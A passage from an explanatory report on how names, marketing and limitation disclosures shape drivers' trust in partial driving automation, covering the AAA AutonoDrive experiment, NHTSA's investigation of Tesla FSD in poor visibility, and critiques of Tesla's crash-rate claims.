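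Some of the extra confidence was justified. Super Cruise does slow down for slower traffic that it detects, so the DriveAssist drivers who doubted it would respond to a motorcycle may have trusted it too little. But the system could not respond to a car moving in from the side, and ten times as many people in the AutonoDrive group as in the DriveAssist group thought it would.

Before the drive, 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the feature would make them more willing to talk on a handheld phone while driving, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group. For eating while driving, the figures were 65% and 27%. The groups did not differ significantly on texting, driving while drowsy or driving after three alcoholic drinks.

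Singer and Jenness would have missed most of this effect if they had asked only general questions about trust. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they trusted the feature to hold its lane and speed, or in how confident they were that it would work as described. They differed when asked about conflicts with other vehicles and about particular hazards. The AutonoDrive materials had mainly reduced the specificity of people's trust.

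### What the drivers did on the road

Singer and Jenness coded where drivers had their hands and feet in four two-minute stretches of video. AutonoDrive drivers kept both hands well away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. The gap was wider in the opening stretch, at 81% compared with 61%. AutonoDrive drivers also kept their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54% for DriveAssist drivers. Super Cruise, the system both groups used, permits driving with hands and feet off the controls, so this behaviour is a sign of confidence rather than misuse. Both groups used the system for over 90% of the route, and their average speeds did not differ significantly.

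Near the end of the outward leg, the system handed back control without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the wheel. Twenty-three per cent of AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to take hold of the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. At 60 mph, a car covers about 134 metres in five seconds.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's public summary (2020) lists this among its key findings, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The analysis included only 76 drivers, so if the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent roughly nine people in one group and two in the other. At the four-second threshold Singer and Jenness had chosen, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.22). Researchers in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short. Some drivers may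 also have waited because they expected the expert beside them to speak up.

The method of instruction had a clearer effect. People who watched the live demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, and they kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who watched the video. They also rated their training as more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group did. A dealer's demonstration could teach buyers how to operate a feature while making them too relaxed about it. The demonstrations also varied with the name. For AutonoDrive, the researcher raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and personally vouched for the system's reliability.

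*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, a 2024 journal article, also describes 90 drivers who learned about a system called either "AutonoDrive" or something more modest. It appears to be the journal version of this experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

### Why accurate instructions still misled

Singer and Jenness write that neither set of materials left out important safety information or included anything false. They seem right about the safety information, but it is hard to accept that nothing was false. The AutonoDrive materials described a Level 2 system as "self-driving" and as "a hands-free and feet-free autonomous driving technology", and both descriptions are wrong by the usage that Smith documents. The experiment therefore shows what happens when complete safety instructions accompany an exaggerated label, as is common in the car market.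 It is weaker evidence that strictly true statements mislead.

The study includes one good test of whether drivers retain accurate information. Both groups learned, correctly, that the system responds only to vehicles in front. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group still knew that it could not respond to vehicles at the sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group, more than half of whom believed that it could.

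Emphasis probably explains part of this. The DriveAssist materials emphasized the point about vehicles in front. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded lively for most of it, then read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. A listener could reasonably infer that the limitations didn't matter much.

Small cuts in the wording also added up to change what the text implied. According to its materials, DriveAssist reduced the need "to frequently steer, brake or accelerate under available operating conditions". The AutonoDrive text dropped "frequently" and the operating conditions, and added that the system takes the stress out of driving. The DriveAssist materials told drivers not to use a hand-held device, while the matching AutonoDrive passage did not mention phones. That missing instruction may explain some of the difference in willingness to make phone calls.

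Instructions can't cover every hazard, so people also have to guess about some, such as the mattresses, deer and tollbooths in the questionnaire. Drivers who think of the system as an assistant will probably guess that it can't cope with a mattress in the road, while those who think of it as self-driving may guess that it can. This would explain why the AutonoDrive group's confidence went so far beyond the abilities described in the materials.

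Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but had to watch the road and be ready to act. The AutonoDrive materials therefore changed people's beliefs about what the car could do but not their understanding of the driver's role. That is still a safety problem, because a driver who expects the car to avoid a collision has less reason to follow the rules closely.

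After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the feature sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they can see that it misleads. The group averages can't establish this, since the drivers who thought the name was misleading may not have been the ones who overestimated the system.

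The experiment's larger weakness is that the name, text, pictures and tone all changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the name.

### "Autonowashing"

Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, named this kind of promotion in *Autonowashing* (2020). She modelled the word on "greenwashing", in which companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Her definition, which the consultancy Guidehouse Insights quotes, covers "unverified or misleading claims" that misrepresent how much human supervision a system needs. A year later, according to Gizmodo Australia, she described autonowashing more broadly, as the gap between the actual capabilities and supervision needs of vehicle automation and the way media and marketing present them.

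The term "autonowashing" has spread. Robertson's (2024) *Iowa Law Review* article gives it its own heading in a part on deceptive automation. In human-factors research, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) cites it as a reason drivers misjudge a system's reliability. The term's popularity shows that people find it useful, but doesn't add evidence that promotion changes behaviour.

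"Full Self-Driving", used for a supervised system, fits both definitions. AutonoDrive is harder to classify because calling it "self-driving" misrepresents the supervision it needs, yet almost everyone who received the materials knew that they had to supervise it. They misjudged the system's ability to avoid collisions, which only the broader definition clearly includes. A regulator who tested advertisements by asking whether viewers knew they must watch the road would have approved AutonoDrive's.

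The broader definition also has a drawback, because a gap between presentation and capability can exist without anyone having made a misleading claim. A journalist may have exaggerated, or a buyer may have confused two products. After interviewing Dixon, The Next Web (2020) wrote of carmakers who "manipulate" nuanced terminology to oversell their cars. The word "manipulate" implies intent, which neither definition requires and which is hard to prove.

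Neither version covers a vague name such as BlueCruise, which leaves nearly half of people with no idea what the driver must do. They also leave out descriptions so cautious that people fail to use a feature that would help them. Autonowashing works as a label for overselling, but it is too narrow to describe everything that can go wrong when makers explain their cars. People who use the term should specify whether they mean a false claim, a misleading emphasis or a mistaken belief.

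### Owners, quick learners and disclaimers

Carmakers and their customers can object that a survey about names alone shows little about owners, who have read the website, met a salesperson and driven the car. The AAA experiment partly addresses this objection, because the gap between its groups remained even though participants received careful instruction, probably more than many buyers get. But the participants weren't owners and had spent no money on the car, and many arrived expecting it to do more of the driving than it could.

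In 2021, researchers at MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power quizzed 4,000 car owners, some of whom had cars with partial automation. Most thought that driver assistance made a car "fully automated" and self-driving, according to Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021). *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025) also found that respondents tended to overestimate the automation level of their own vehicles.

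In the British survey, 52% of people who had driven with driver assistance were wrong about the attention that Full Self-Driving needs, compared with 38% of those who had not. Experience may not have caused the difference, because the people who had it were younger and more often male, and younger people and men were more inclined to give a wrong answer than to admit they didn't know. Drivers also learn very little about Level 2 from most of the features on the survey's list, such as parking aids and blind-spot monitoring. Still, the figures don't support the idea that familiarity alone corrects the error.

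The AAA results give little support to the argument that buyers learn quickly once they start driving. The groups differed significantly in all eight collision situations before the drive and in only three afterwards, but the gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, significantly so in five situations. The AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly in any of the eight. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight bend also rose, from 27% to 62%. The motorway was dry, quiet and in daylight, so drivers rarely had a chance to discover a mistake. The experiment covers only the first half hour or so of use, and owners might still learn a good deal over several months.

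Makers also publish disclaimers, which can teach people their duty, as the 88 correct answers show. The disclaimers did much less to correct the AutonoDrive group's beliefs about the car. A disclaimer typically tells drivers to stay attentive, while the name and pictures give them reason to think little will go wrong.

Tesla added a disclaimer, "(Supervised)", to the name Full Self-Driving. Moss and colleagues conclude that it does not necessarily make things clearer, because 44% of people were wrong about the attention needed under either name. Their detailed figures are more favourable. The share who thought that no attention was needed fell from 12% to 4% with the disclaimer, and many people seem to have moved to the less serious error of thinking that some attention was enough. Fewer people also thought they could take their hands off the wheel (22% with the disclaimer, 32% without) or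 use a hand-held phone (12% with, 18% without).

Adding one word to the name helped, but most people were still wrong or unsure. The same people judged both versions, which may have drawn their attention to the difference, whereas a buyer who sees only one name has nothing to compare it with.

A maker could instead choose a name that needs no correction. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) tested this with 37 employees of the German federal road research institute. One group saw displays with descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode hands-off", and short reminders of the user's role. The other saw marketing-style names, such as "Pilot Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders. The first group correctly answered 73% of the questions about their role, compared with 50% for the second. Six of the 19 people shown descriptive names could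 rank them by automation level, but none of the 18 shown marketing-style names could.

The descriptive displays did not significantly improve people's knowledge of which activities were allowed, such as watching a film or taking a nap (53% correct against 44%). With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The displays also combined names with reminders, and more than half of the first group said they had relied on the reminders. All participants had read an explanation of the user roles beforehand, which most car buyers will not have done.

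## What happens when drivers are told about a system's weaknesses

A descriptive name can help drivers understand their role, but it can't cover the conditions in which the car performs badly. Drivers depend on the maker's limitation disclosures to learn where a system is weak or must not be used. Many disclosures concern weather and light, which affect each type of sensor differently.

### How weather affects cameras, radar and lidar

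A camera records the light that reaches it from each direction, and software picks out objects largely by their contrast with the background. Fog droplets scatter the light coming from an object and also scatter daylight into the lens, so distant things fade to grey. The loss is exponential:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3d/V)

In fog, visibility (V) is the distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a lorry 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast, and a car at 60 mph covers those 50 metres in less than two seconds. A driver's eyes are subject to the same loss of contrast, but a person and a program may need different amounts of contrast to recognise a lorry, so a driver who can see something in fog can't conclude that the car has detected it.

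Low sun overloads part of the image, and stray light inside the lens and windscreen hides dark objects nearby. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then it loses detail in the shadows.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. Most car radars use a wavelength of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the signal. Radar measures distance and speed well but gives only a coarse idea of shape, and it can't read a traffic light. A bridge or a metal sign can produce an echo much like that of a stationary car. Designers often make the software ignore some echoes from stationary objects to prevent needless braking, which can cause the car to miss a vehicle that has stopped.

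Lidar does the same job with laser pulses and builds a detailed three-dimensional picture. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But its wavelength, about a thousandth of a millimetre, is short enough for fog droplets to scatter the light, and each pulse crosses the fog twice. If the same fog dims infrared as much as visible light, only about 5% of a pulse's energy escapes scattering on the way to the lorry and back.

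| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Overloaded image, hidden objects | No real effect | Some extra noise |
| Fog | Low contrast | Little effect | Weak returns, false echoes |
| Airborne dust | Low contrast, dirty lens | Little effect | Weak returns, false echoes |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens, spray | Weaker echoes, some clutter | Weak returns, false echoes |
| Snow | Covered lens, hidden lane markings | Blocked if wet snow builds up on it | False echoes, covered sensor |

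A car with several kinds of sensor can rely on one when another works poorly, though its software must resolve conflicts between their readings. Tesla began leaving radar out of its cars in May 2021. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would work better than cameras alone. Musk argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Whether or not he was right about radar, glare, fog and dust weaken cameras, the only type of sensor on which Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies.

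### Why some clear roads are difficult too

At a busy junction, vehicles hide one another and people negotiate priority with small movements. The software has to work out which traffic light governs its lane and predict what a dozen road users will do as they react to one another. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, NHTSA notes that the violations seem to occur most often at intersections, which is partly to be expected because many traffic rules apply mainly there.

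At roadworks, old lane markings lead one way and cones another, the stored map no longer matches the road, and a worker's hand signal may override a green light. Emergency vehicles often stop at odd angles, partly across a lane, and their flashing lights can disrupt a camera's exposure. In 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after eleven crashes at scenes where emergency crews were at work.

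A carmaker can easily tell drivers to take over at roadworks, because drivers can recognise them. A warning about "complex traffic" is less useful, because drivers judge complexity by what they find difficult themselves, and the car may struggle at a junction that seems simple to them.

### How owners learn about the limits

Owners' manuals list many weaknesses. Tesla's manual has long warned that bright sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow can impair its driver assistance. The length of these lists is part of the problem, because a warning about fog may appear among a dozen others that the owner never needs.

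On-screen consent reaches more people because drivers can't skip it altogether. Tesla, for example, has required drivers to accept a notice before they first use Autopilot's steering, which says that they must keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car. A notice like this covers the driver's duty but not the conditions in which the system is likely to fail. Drivers also see it when they are impatient to try the feature.

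Many sellers explain less than they could. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed American owners of recent cars for *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Only about half of those who had bought from a dealer remembered being offered training in the assistance features. Nearly 90% of those offered training accepted it, so lack of interest can't explain why so many went without training.

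The same survey found that a third of owners with automatic emergency braking did not realise that it depended on cameras or sensors that dirt, ice or snow could block. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits or wrongly thought it could reliably detect vehicles passing at very high speed. These features are simpler than partial automation (Level 2), and the survey is now eight years old. But many of the warnings in the manual are based on the fact that snow can block a sensor, which some owners didn't know.

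### One cruise control, three descriptions

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) describes the classic experiment on disclosure. The researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each a different description of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front.

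Beggiato and Krems gave three groups of drivers different accounts of the same system. One group read a correct account, which included the situations the system could not handle. The second read an incomplete, idealised account that left those problems out, and the third read an incorrect account that added problems that never occurred. All the drivers then drove the same 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times over six weeks. The researchers repeatedly measured the drivers' trust in the system, their acceptance of it and their mental models of it.

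| Description | Trust and acceptance over the three drives | Mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | The profile towards which the other groups moved |
| Incomplete, problems left out | Fell throughout, with no recovery | Moved towards the correct group's |
| Incorrect, false problems added | Started lower, then rose steadily | Moved towards the correct group's as unconfirmed problems faded |

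The correct group and the incomplete group experienced the same failures, but only the incomplete group lost trust. Beggiato and Krems conclude that failures do not reduce trust if drivers know about them beforehand. An unexpected failure makes drivers doubt the rest of the description, since they cannot tell what else the maker left out.

This result is encouraging for makers who worry that honesty will put customers off. The experiment didn't measure how much trust the system deserved, so it doesn't show that the correct group's trust was well calibrated. Some of the fall in the incomplete group's trust was a reasonable correction, since those drivers had started from an idealised account.

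More worryingly, problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. This helped the incorrect group in the experiment, because the warnings that faded were false. But a driver on the road can't tell a false warning from a true one about something rare. Almost every owner may come to think the warning about fog is unnecessary, including the few who later need it.

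The experiment had only about 17 people in each group and lasted six weeks. Owners may go years without encountering a failure mentioned in the manual, which gives them much longer to forget the warning. A single briefing at the time of sale is therefore a poor way to teach rare hazards, even if the buyer understands it fully.

### Manuals, tutorials and warnings in later experiments

In Kraus's simulator experiments, reported in *The more you know*, drivers' trust dropped temporarily when an automated car malfunctioned, then recovered as the drive continued without errors. Drivers who had received more open information about the system beforehand did not show this drop.

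A manual can work when people read it. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, gave 24 people either an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial or only general information before they used an automated car in a simulator. The manual and the tutorial improved people's understanding and their handling of the controls. The groups were tiny and were tested straight after the training, so the study doesn't show how much owners remember months later. It does suggest that the main problem with manuals is that drivers don't read them.

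Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) raised or lowered drivers' trust by varying the introduction they received. In *Introduction matters*, 40 people drove a simulated Level 3 car for 17 minutes and had to take over once to avoid hitting an obstacle. Those given the trust-promoting introduction took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than those given the trust-lowering one. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

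That is strong evidence that what drivers hear before a drive can affect what happens in an emergency, but weaker evidence that the cautious drivers understood the car better. Someone who distrusts a car in every situation will also be ready for an emergency. A short drive that includes an emergency doesn't show the drawback of this distrust, which is that the same driver might leave a useful system switched off over a year of ordinary trips.

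In the invented example of a car that drives well on clear motorways and badly in fog, a user who always lets the car drive gains roughly 20 units over 50 trips. A warning about fog would add about 19 more. A warning so general that the user stopped using the system would lose the original 20.

### When disclosure improves discrimination

Two recent studies of AI advice, neither involving cars, measured this difference more directly than most driving experiments have. Both show how lay users use information about a system's weaknesses.

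In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 British adults judged 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some received little information about the program beforehand. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A limitation group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

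The limitation group, which was told about the weakness, trusted individual predictions about six points more on a scale from 0 to 100 than the low-information group did. Perhaps they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or the extra explanation made the program seem more familiar. The examples may also have contributed, because trust did not differ significantly between the limitation group and the group that saw the same types of example without the warning.

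Higher trust was not clearly better calibrated. The study compared people's trust ratings with six benchmarks of the program's performance. The gap between trust and performance differed significantly between the limitation and low-information groups on only three of them. The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the briefing added about 3%. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

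The warning may have had little effect because it was too general. People learned that a small change to a photograph could alter the result, but not which of the 15 photographs were sensitive enough for this to happen. Similarly, a driver who reads that "performance may be reduced in poor visibility" doesn't learn how thick fog has to be to affect the system.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested the effect of telling people how reliable an AI model is in particular cases. They asked 272 Americans to guess whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some of these saw only its prediction, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. To produce this last figure, the researchers trained a second model on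 the first one's mistakes to identify the kinds of people the first model tended to get wrong.

The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose four errors in which the confidence and similar-case figures were low, giving participants fair warning, and four in which the figures were misleadingly high. The table shows how each type of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with people who saw only its predictions. The percentages come from converting the study's regression results into odds.

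| Information added to the prediction | Correct decisions | Odds of following the AI when it was right | When it was wrong and the figure was low | When it was wrong and the figure was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | Up 32% | Up 38% | Up 31% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | Up 106% | Down 39% | Up 179% |
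| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | Up 123% | Down 45% | Up 88% |

People who worked without the AI got 78.0% right. The overall accuracy figure made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, although the two increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance. It didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The figures for particular cases did, and people who saw them did better than either the AI or people working without it.

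But high figures misled people when the AI was wrong. Once people have learned that a low figure means the AI may be wrong, they treat a high one as reassurance. Behzad and colleagues think the AI's accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than its confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The participants had time to think and learned after every guess whether they were right. Drivers have only seconds to react, and after an uneventful trip they rarely find out how close the system came to failing. The danger in the last column could be greater in a car because drivers get fewer chances to discover that a lack of warning doesn't guarantee safety.

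These experiments suggest that a disclosure helps drivers tell dangerous trips from safe ones when they can connect it to something they can observe at the time. "Take over when you can't see the second lamp post ahead" would be more useful than "use caution in fog", provided the engineers had tested that distance. A general warning can make drivers more careful or, if it comes across as candour, more trusting, but it doesn't help them recognise the dangerous trip in either case. A warning from the car during the drive is the most specific kind, but it depends on the car detecting its own weakness.

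### The investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

EA26002, the US regulator's investigation of FSD in poor visibility, centers on whether Tesla's cars can detect that weakness. Four crashes prompted NHTSA to begin a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024. By 18 March 2026, when the case moved to an engineering analysis, it covered nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

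When Tesla moved to cameras alone in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA suspects that this software alerts drivers too late or not at all. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

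These findings are preliminary, and the agency has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. Nobody can calculate FSD's crash rate in fog from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, because nobody has published how many miles it has driven in fog. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would leave that rate unknown.

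In its July request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA cites the reported circumstances of the nine crashes in suggesting that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. If so, they had not absorbed the manual's warnings or did not connect them with what they saw through the windscreen.

### The 15 public statements

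In Request 12, the agency quotes 15 statements, 11 by Tesla and 4 by Musk. For each one, it asks whether the statement matches what Tesla designed the system to do and what the system has done in tests or on the road, whether it implies more capability or automation than the system has, and whether Tesla has taken or planned steps to correct or clarify it.

| Subject | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
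| Weather and roads | 4 | Musk: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" |
| Rare or unexpected events | 2 | Tesla: FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare" |
| The driver's attention | 4 | Musk, on whether a driver could text: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" |
| Degree of automation | 3 | Tesla: "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car" |
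| Safety | 2 | Tesla: "a computer must make all driving decisions" |

Musk made the "all conditions" claim in reply to a post whose video said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The claim could just mean that the system stays on in those conditions, which might be true. But most readers would probably take it to mean that FSD drives well in them, especially since Musk was replying to someone who had said it didn't. A driver who read both the reply and the manual would get two different accounts of FSD in fog from the same company, and the reply is much shorter and easier to remember.

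Another post claims that Tesla's worldwide fleet covers half a million miles, a lifetime of driving, every three and a half minutes, so FSD can handle any strange event a driver meets. That doesn't follow, because the figure covers the whole fleet, with no separate count for FSD, and even a large total may include few miles in fog. More driving in good weather also wouldn't increase the contrast a camera gets in bad weather.

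The statements about attention directly contradict the driver's duty. One video Musk shared shows a driver making an espresso, reclining the seat until the wheel is out of reach, and suggesting that a nap might be possible. Someone in that position couldn't respond to a late alert, however clear.

NHTSA had raised the conflict before. In May 2024 it asked Tesla to "revisit its communications" so that they matched its instructions to users (Krisher, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*). Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, later questioned a function that seemed to recommend switching on FSD when a driver might be drowsy. Topka noted that the manuals require hands on the wheel and constant attention, and asked whether Tesla still held to that. One public statement that worried Topka, an August 2025 promise that an update would reduce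 the need for driver attention, is also among the 15.

None of this proves that any of the 15 statements misled a driver in the nine crashes. The agency has not reported what those drivers had read or watched. Several of the posts date from 2025 or 2026, so they can't have influenced the driver in the fatal crash of November 2023.

### The weakened "FSD Degraded" alert

NHTSA writes that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It also asks which alerts drivers can swipe away.

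Tesla may have had a good reason to change the alert. If the old one often sounded when the cameras could see clearly, drivers would have learned to ignore it, and a quieter one might have kept their goodwill. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that followed, and what the tradeoffs were. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but probably make it miss fog more often.

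Still, a silent yellow message works only if the driver looks at the screen. The change also weakened the only disclosure that could have applied to fog or glare as the driver met it. Whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes is unknown, because the agency hasn't published when it was made or which version of the alert each car had.

Updates make it harder for owners to know which warnings still apply. In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed a way of processing camera data, called "direct photon-counting", that eliminated the effect of glare. NHTSA is now asking which hardware and software versions can use this method. An owner who heard the announcement had no easy way to tell whether the manual's warning about sunlight still applied to their car.

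### What Tesla has answered

NHTSA comes closest to asking whether drivers' trust is calibrated in Request 19, which seeks Tesla's assessment of how closely consumers' expectations in reduced visibility match what the system can do, along with any supporting research. In Request 18, the agency asks for every way Tesla tells consumers about the system's limits, before and during ownership. In Request 8, it asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With full answers, the agency could compare what drivers believe with the cameras' measured performance.

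Tesla asked for more time to answer part of the letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the nine crashes, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the list of driver alerts. The answers on the 15 statements, the yellow alert, detection distances and consumers' understanding were still due on 12 August.

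Both dates have passed, but no public version of Tesla's answers seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have ordered a recall or closed the case. The answers may stay confidential. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response to an earlier set of questions in 2025, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version was available.

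## Published safety figures and independent tests

Buyers judge how often a system fails from crash rates, which mostly come from the makers, and from independent testers' grades. Disclosures about fog or glare don't include this information. For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, which, if true, would make leaving the system off a serious mistake.

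### What a fair comparison needs

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven (the exposure). To compare an automated system with human drivers, a researcher needs both numbers for each, collected in the same way.

A comparison of crash rates between driverless cars and human drivers should, above all, count the same kind of crash. Companies with driverless cars have had to report very minor contacts, while most people call the police only after something worse. Waymo cites federal estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. A company would therefore look much worse than it is if it compared all its crashes with police records, and much better than it is if it compared only its severe crashes with a broader group of human crashes.

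Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure must also count vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that used the first number as its benchmark would make its cars look over 70% worse than they are.

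A comparison of crash rates with and without automation should use miles driven on similar roads, since there are far fewer crashes per mile on motorways than in towns. The cars should be of similar age, because newer ones have better brakes, warnings and crash protection. If a human can take over from the system, the researcher needs a rule for how recently the system must have been on before a crash for the crash to be included in its total.

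A crash rate needs a range to show how much of it could be due to chance. Four crashes are compatible with a true average of about one to ten, while 400 are compatible with about 360 to 440. More miles narrow the range around the rate, but they don't correct a comparison that uses different roads or different definitions of a crash.

### Tesla's "10 times safer"

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, first made the claim in July 2025 and told investors that it would help sell cars. Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated it in November. In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of the statistics behind the claim. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for the article.

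The largest error was the use of two different definitions of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if the airbags went off, but took its figure for other drivers from federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off the airbags. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. In his comparison, Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it. Tesla could have made the same comparison, because the federal data it used recorded whether airbags had gone off.

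Benedetti warned that three isn't the true ratio either, because the two sides still differ in other ways.

| Remaining difference | Effect on Tesla's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Teslas average 4.1 years old, and all US vehicles 12.8 | Raises it |
| Drivers use the system mostly on highways | Raises it |
| Drivers can switch the system off when traffic gets difficult | Probably raises it |
| Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on in the last 5 seconds, while federal reporting rules use 30 | Raises it |
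| A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla | Raises it |
| Police records miss some crashes by other drivers | Lowers it |
| A human supervises the system | Raises it, if readers take the figure to describe the software alone |

When a driver takes over from a car in trouble and then crashes, the reporting window determines whether the crash is counted under FSD. If the driver switches FSD off ten seconds before hitting something, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. A 30-second window would include it, but would also include some crashes that drivers caused after an ordinary takeover. The best cut-off is unclear, though a longer one can only add to Tesla's count of FSD crashes.

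Tesla's data give a rough idea of how much vehicle age and road type affect crash rates. *Article 39*, a dashboard of statistics supporting the company's application for European approval, covers crashes in North America from January to October 2025. Manually driven Teslas without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, mostly early models, had 2.3 times as many airbag crashes per mile as manually driven Teslas with them. FSD is used for a greater share of highway miles than manual driving is, which makes it look about 1.3 times safer than it would on the mix of roads that manual drivers use.

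These two factors multiply to about three, enough to cancel the whole advantage that remained after Benedetti's correction. A threefold advantage could therefore easily come from newer cars on easier roads. This isn't an estimate of FSD's real effect, because the early Teslas may differ from the average American car in more than their safety features, and the factors come from a different period and a different mix of Tesla systems.

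More fundamentally, crash statistics omit the mistakes that a supervising driver catches in time to prevent a crash. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then let drivers "text and drive, essentially". Those statistics couldn't justify that step, however good they were, because Tesla required the drivers to watch the road. Six months later, Tesla still hadn't allowed drivers to text.

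### Tesla's current method and its defence

In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, which made the comparison fairer because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways. Tesla now says that FSD has about seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, or about 85% fewer. According to Reuters, it still compares its own airbag crashes with other drivers' tow-away crashes. If correcting for this has about as large an effect as before, the ratio falls from seven to a little over two, before adjusting for the other differences.

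In its account of the method, as it stood in March 2026, Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match of three possible baselines. It considers police-reported crashes in general too mild, because about 72% of them involve only property damage, and fatal crashes too severe. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Tesla didn't pick out the airbag crashes.

Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and other roads, which aren't available in the government data. It estimated them by assuming that American drivers have the same pattern of crashes across the two kinds of road as people driving Teslas manually. The company acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the US average, but still says the benefit of FSD is "clear and undeniable". Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

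Ten of the 11 researchers told Reuters that the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had been similarly critical when the revised figures came out, writing in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the report's claims had so many holes that readers could conclude nothing useful from it.

Tesla has claimed that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. To reach this number, it assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and would be at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replaced.

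### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

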